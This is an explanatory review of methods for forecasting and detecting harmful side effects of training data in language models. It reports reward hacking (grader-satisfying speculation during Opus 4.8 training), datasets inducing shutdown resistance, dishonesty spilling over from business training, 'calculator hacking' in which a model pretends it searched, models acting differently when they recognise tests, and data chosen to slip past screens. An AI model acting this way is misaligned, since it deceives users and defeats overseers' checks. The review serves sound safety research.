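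One possible reason is that the forecaster learned to predict answers to multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model behaves in a long conversation. Another is that finding the right training examples may not be enough to forecast the model's behavior. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, removed examples that showed certain traits from the fine-tuning data of Olmo, an open language model. For most of the traits, such as a liberal lean or heavy use of bold text, this had little effect on the trained model.

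### Datasets chosen to be surprising

The benchmark's harmful datasets openly contain bad answers, even if a safety monitor misses them. Ye and colleagues studied a harder problem, in which 6,575 small datasets look like ordinary chatbot training data but each induce one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, encouraging drunk driving or speaking like a person from the nineteenth century. They asked 21 machine-learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 of these datasets and compared their predictions with GPT-5.6 Sol's.

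| Answers counted as correct | Guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the dataset induces | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the behaviour it was designed to induce | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

Guessing is right half the time in the first row because the average dataset induced about four of the eight behaviours listed as options. Ye and colleagues discovered this after the study and changed the scoring to allow for it. The researchers' forecasts were slightly better than guessing under both scoring rules.

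GPT-5.6 Sol's 86% is less impressive than it looks, because 43 of the 64 datasets made the small test model, Qwen3-1.7B, more likely to resist shutdown. A forecaster that always predicted this would be right about 67% of the time, more often than the human researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted it in most of the trials where it missed the intended behaviour, which accounts for most of the difference between 57% and 86%. The increase in resistance may be partly drift, since Ye and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes Qwen3-1.7B more willing to engage with questions about shutdown that it used to answer with a standard disclaimer. The 57% is therefore better evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol can read a dataset, and it is still far above the researchers' 21%. However, GPT-5.6 Sol had the whole dataset, while the researchers saw ten examples unless they asked for more, which they did in about a third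 of trials.

Choosing from a list is much easier than making an open forecast, because the reader knows what to look for and a partial clue may be enough to rule out most of the options. Every dataset in this test also induced at least one of the listed behaviours, so there were no harmless datasets to raise false alarms about. When Claude Opus 4.8 named up to four possible side effects of each dataset in the collection without a list, one of its suggestions fully matched the intended behaviour for only 19% of the datasets. Another 37% had a partial match. A developer with a new dataset has no such list either, and also has to consider that nothing may go wrong.

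How Ye and colleagues chose the datasets also affects these figures. They built the collection partly by searching for datasets whose effects language models failed to predict, so accuracy on ordinary training data could be higher. For the human study, they used the results of three GPT-5.6 models to select equal numbers of datasets where none, one, two or all three had identified the intended behaviour. This fixed the three models' average accuracy at 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the three, so its 57% is weak evidence of how well it would do on other data. The human researchers were 24 points above chance on the datasets where all three models had identified the behaviour and only 5 points above where all three had missed it, which suggests that people and models find the same datasets difficult.

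Some of the apparent surprise comes from the scoring. All three models missed the intended behaviour in 44% of 540 datasets checked from an extended version of the collection. The figure fell to 28% when any behaviour the dataset induced counted as correct.

Trial runs on other models are also less informative for the most surprising datasets. Of the datasets whose effects all three GPT-5.6 models had predicted, 84% had the same effect on all five other models that Ye and colleagues tried, compared with 53% of those whose effects all three had missed. When the researchers trained the original model again on the 540 datasets, only 66% passed the same test for their intended behaviour a second time, and most of those that failed had weak effects. No forecaster could reliably predict effects that vary when the same model is retrained on the same data.

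## Are any of these forecasts reliable enough for safety screening?

No published forecast is accurate enough to clear a training dataset on its own, but the best could help a developer decide which datasets to inspect first. If a developer clears a dataset because of a forecast and skips safety tests on the trained model, any harm the forecast misses can reach users, while a false alarm wastes only time or useful data. A missed harm does less damage if the developer uses the forecast only to rank datasets for inspection and still tests every trained model.

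A forecast could also help a developer choose which behaviours to test after training. An unnecessary test takes little effort, but any behaviour the forecast misses goes untested. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, however, reading the training data did not help with this choice.

### How rare harm changes the result

Sensitivity is the share of harmful datasets that a screen flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it lets through. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, and the best forecaster in the benchmark scored 69.7%. Suppose that sensitivity and specificity both equal 69.7% and that a developer screens 1,000 datasets. The last two rows show what better screens would achieve.

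| Datasets that are harmful | Sensitivity and specificity | Alarms | Alarms that are right | Harmful datasets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 69.7% | 390 | 39% | 67 of 220 |
| 1% | 69.7% | 307 | 2% | 3 of 10 |
| 1% | 90% | 108 | 8% | 1 of 10 |
| 1% | 99% | 20 | 50% | 0.1 of 10 |

In the second row, a developer who dropped every flagged dataset would lose 300 of the 990 harmless ones to remove 7 of the 10 harmful ones. Passing the screen lowers a dataset's chance of being harmful only from 1% to 0.44%. The screen misses about 30% of harmful datasets whatever the base rate. The 22% is the share of harmful cases in the benchmark's test set, which reflects the researchers' choice of datasets, many with planted failures. Nobody has published the share for a large developer's ordinary training data.

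At a base rate of 1%, a useful screen would need a sensitivity and specificity of about 99%. Half the datasets it flagged would then be harmful, compared with only about one in 10,000 of those it cleared. Demonstrating such a low miss rate would take a much larger test set than the benchmark's, which has about 94 harmful cases from at most nine datasets. Even catching all of 300 independent harmful cases would only just show, at 95% confidence, that a screen misses fewer than 1%.

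The calculation also treats each dataset as one case, but a case in the benchmark is one failure in one model after training on one dataset. A developer who checked a harmless dataset for all 16 failures would get at least one false alarm 99.7% of the time if the errors were independent. The errors are probably correlated, since the scores for different failures rise and fall together. Fewer datasets would then have false alarms, but a forecaster that missed one failure would also be likely to miss others.

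Most similarity measures cannot be placed in the table because researchers have rarely reported the measures' sensitivity and specificity for harm. A cut-off that worked in one setting might also fail in another, since even the ranking of the measures changes between settings.

### The business training of Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic describes a case of spillover in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's abilities and safety. The previous model, Opus 4.7, had been trained in business skills and in resisting hostile AI agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left the training out of Opus 4.8. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulated retail business run by the company Andon Labs, the new model did not show the same misbehaviour, but it made less money because it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals.

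Ye and colleagues describe the cause as a dataset, but Anthropic describes it as training and cites it as an example of how "training environments" affect alignment. That term usually refers to reinforcement learning. If it does here, the model produced its own answers, and there may have been no fixed set of answers for a forecaster to read before training.

The training material is not public, so outsiders cannot test whether a similarity measure would have flagged it. A measure based on topic would probably have rated negotiation as very different from questions about honesty, and the developer would have expected no spillover under the usual assumption that dissimilar tasks have little effect on each other. Comparing the material's gradients with those of dishonest answers looks more promising, since bluffing a supplier and misleading a user might push a model's weights in similar directions.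 A person or model that read the material with honesty in mind might also have become suspicious, but might suspect every dataset about sales or bargaining, most of which could be harmless.

Opus 4.8 is also easier than Opus 4.7 to mislead with prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator thezvi strongly suspects that this is because Anthropic removed the training against hostile agents. This is an inference from the timing, but it shows how a false alarm could do harm by leading a developer to remove useful training.

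### Small patterns in large mixtures

Developers turn a language model into an assistant by training it on many separate datasets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that models also learn accidental patterns from these datasets. They traced several patterns to their source in the fine-tuning data for Tülu 3. Ai2, which developed Tülu 3, has published all 940,000 examples.

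About 250 of these examples correct a false claim about an invention. In one, the user asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the assistant answers that he didn't. The trained model also rejected true claims phrased the same way, denying that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Another 220 examples teach the model that Ai2 created it, and the model sometimes claimed that Ai2 also created other companies' models. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, with 85% of those uses in one coding dataset, and the model sometimes responded to formal language with code the user hadn't requested.

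Murray and colleagues retrained models on different mixtures to test what caused the invention error. Removing the false-invention examples reduced the error, and so did adding examples that confirm true inventions. The error also became less common when they kept the false-invention examples but removed the rest of that dataset, about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. The side effect therefore depended on the whole mixture, and forecasting from each dataset separately could miss it.

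Dataset averages would almost certainly have missed it as well. The 250 examples make up 0.03% of the data, so they would barely change an average representation or a Task2Vec vector. An auditor who read 200 random examples from the full mixture would have about a 5% chance of seeing even one. An auditor of the smaller dataset would probably see four or five, but each answer is correct, and the problem is the absence of similar questions with true premises. Comparing the training examples directly with the Franklin question would have shown a high similarity, but someone would first have had to think of that question. The similarity also would not have shown that the model would get it wrong.

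Similarity is more useful once someone has found the bad behaviour. Murray and colleagues' tracing tool, TURF, identifies the features that make an answer wrong and finds the 1,000 most similar response features in the training data. It then counts the features shared by the prompts that led to those responses. For the unrequested code, 831 of the 1,000 matches had prompts in formal language.

### Harder conditions than the tests

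A screen would also have to work on models stronger than those used to build it. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, larger models became more misaligned, with a correlation between size and misalignment of 0.67 after training on insecure code and 0.90 after training on reckless medical advice. Chen and colleagues held out their strongest models, but those were still weaker than the models they prompted to make forecasts.

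They also tested only supervised fine-tuning, on datasets of 1,000 examples. Murray and colleagues found preliminary evidence that reinforcement learning can weaken or strengthen side effects a model has already learned, and they consider the size of the change hard to predict. Some mathematics examples had taught Tülu 3 to write code for a tool it didn't have and to invent the results. This habit persisted through later reinforcement learning on mathematics, even though it often led to wrong answers.

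Someone might also deliberately choose data that look harmless. Ye and colleagues searched for such datasets using a small open model as the judge, then tested them on three GPT-5.6 models not used in the search. In 20% of the datasets, all three models missed the intended behaviour, though the strict scoring somewhat inflates this figure. Keeping a screen secret may therefore not protect it, because data that fool one model can also fool others.

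Finally, a forecasting method that needs a definition of each failure cannot predict one that nobody has listed. Chen and colleagues suggest detecting unknown failures by measuring how strongly a dataset pushes a model towards misbehaviour in general, but they have not tested this. It probably would not help with Tülu 3's mistakes, because nothing in the examples about inventions or Ai2 is harmful.

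### Testing during and after training

An alternative to forecasting is to train a small model on the data and measure the effect. Ye and colleagues built their datasets to affect a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 72% of them had the same effect on all five other models tested, the largest with 14 billion. But a small model can also miss a problem that appears in larger ones. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, the only two open models that became misaligned with both random seeds after training on insecure code had more than 200 billion parameters, and a trial on a model with 8 billion would have found no misalignment.

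Tests at intermediate checkpoints avoid this problem because they use the model the developer intends to release. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model about every five steps during a run of roughly 40 steps. At each checkpoint, they compared the model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, and they looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure-code model was not significantly more misaligned. Seven combinations of model and random seed became misaligned by the end. In five, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared. In the other two, it had learned 75% and 87%.

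Early stopping worked less well when the training data were closer to the behaviour at risk. Reckless medical advice misaligned all twelve models, on average after only 39% of the task, and no checkpoint reached 90% of the task with alignment unharmed. Monitoring one behaviour was also not enough, because only five of the 15 cases with a decline in general alignment or truthfulness showed a decline in both. An early-stopped model may retain some of the problem. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

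In reinforcement learning, developers can also inspect the model's behaviour during training. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.7 to summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Opus 4.8. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated about satisfying the grader in ways that departed from the task's stated intent. Dataset similarity could hardly have revealed this, because the behaviour appeared in the model's own attempts at the tasks.

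Automated searches look for side effects in the finished model. SURF, built by Murray and colleagues, starts with a written description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. It generates prompts with different combinations of features, scores the model's answers, and uses the features of the worst cases more often in the next round. Murray and colleagues used it to find Claude Haiku 4.5 denying that 5 + 8 = 13 and then giving 13 as the correct answer. The search can show that a failure exists, but not how often users will encounter it.

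Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, developed a search for side effects that doesn't need a list of failures to look for. They give the same prompts to a model before and after a change. One language model reads 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference, and another tries to use that description to tell which version wrote new answers. The method keeps only differences that pass a statistical test. When Pope and colleagues instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas, the search identified the persona in every run, though an explicit instruction probably changes a model's answers more than most side effects do.

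They also tested a version of Llama 3 8B after editing ten facts in it, some of them apparently related to Albania. The edited model brought up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union where they were irrelevant, and it was more likely to justify harm or deception. A standard yes-or-no test had shown almost no change. The search proposed 200 differences for each model, which cost about $0.09 each, or about $18 per model. It can find only differences that its prompts bring out. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, it found no differences on 135 sets of prompts about personality, but about ten on 50 sets that asked the model to complete factual text.

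In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) simulated deployment by taking real conversations between users and an earlier ChatGPT model, cutting each off after a user's message, and having the new model write the next answer. The forecast for each type of failure is the share of these answers that a grader marks as showing it. Realistic prompts matter because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. A detector based on GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated deployments.

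For failures whose real frequency changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the types of failure that OpenAI's existing tests also covered, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests. But across all 20 types of failure in GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and they may be able to fix those differences.

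The simulation can also reveal failures that nobody listed in advance. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated audit of simulated conversations would have found it before release. But the simulation is likely to miss very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. The simulation also doesn't show which dataset caused a failure unless the developer trains a second model without that dataset.

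### When a weak forecast helps

These tests all require at least some training, so a forecast that takes little compute is still useful before training begins. In the example with 10 harmful datasets in 1,000, inspecting the 307 flagged datasets would find 7 of the harmful ones, while inspecting 307 at random would find 3. An early warning may also lead to an easy fix, such as adding questions about true inventions to Tülu 3's data.

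A forecast that a dataset is safe can be dangerous because people may skip later tests. Suppose, with invented figures, that ordinary tests of the trained model catch 80% of harmful datasets and more thorough tests catch 95%. The same forecast can reduce the harm that gets through if it leads to the more thorough tests, or increase it if it replaces testing.

| Policy | Harmful datasets missed, of 10 |
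|---|---|
| Ordinary tests for every dataset, no forecast | 2.0 |
| Ordinary tests for flagged datasets, none for the rest | 4.4 |
| Thorough tests for flagged datasets, ordinary tests for the rest | 1.0 |

Using the forecast to skip tests more than doubles the number of misses, while using it to direct extra tests halves that number. The table assumes that the forecast and the tests make independent errors, which is optimistic if both cover the same list of behaviours. A dataset that causes an unlisted failure could then pass the forecast and every later test.
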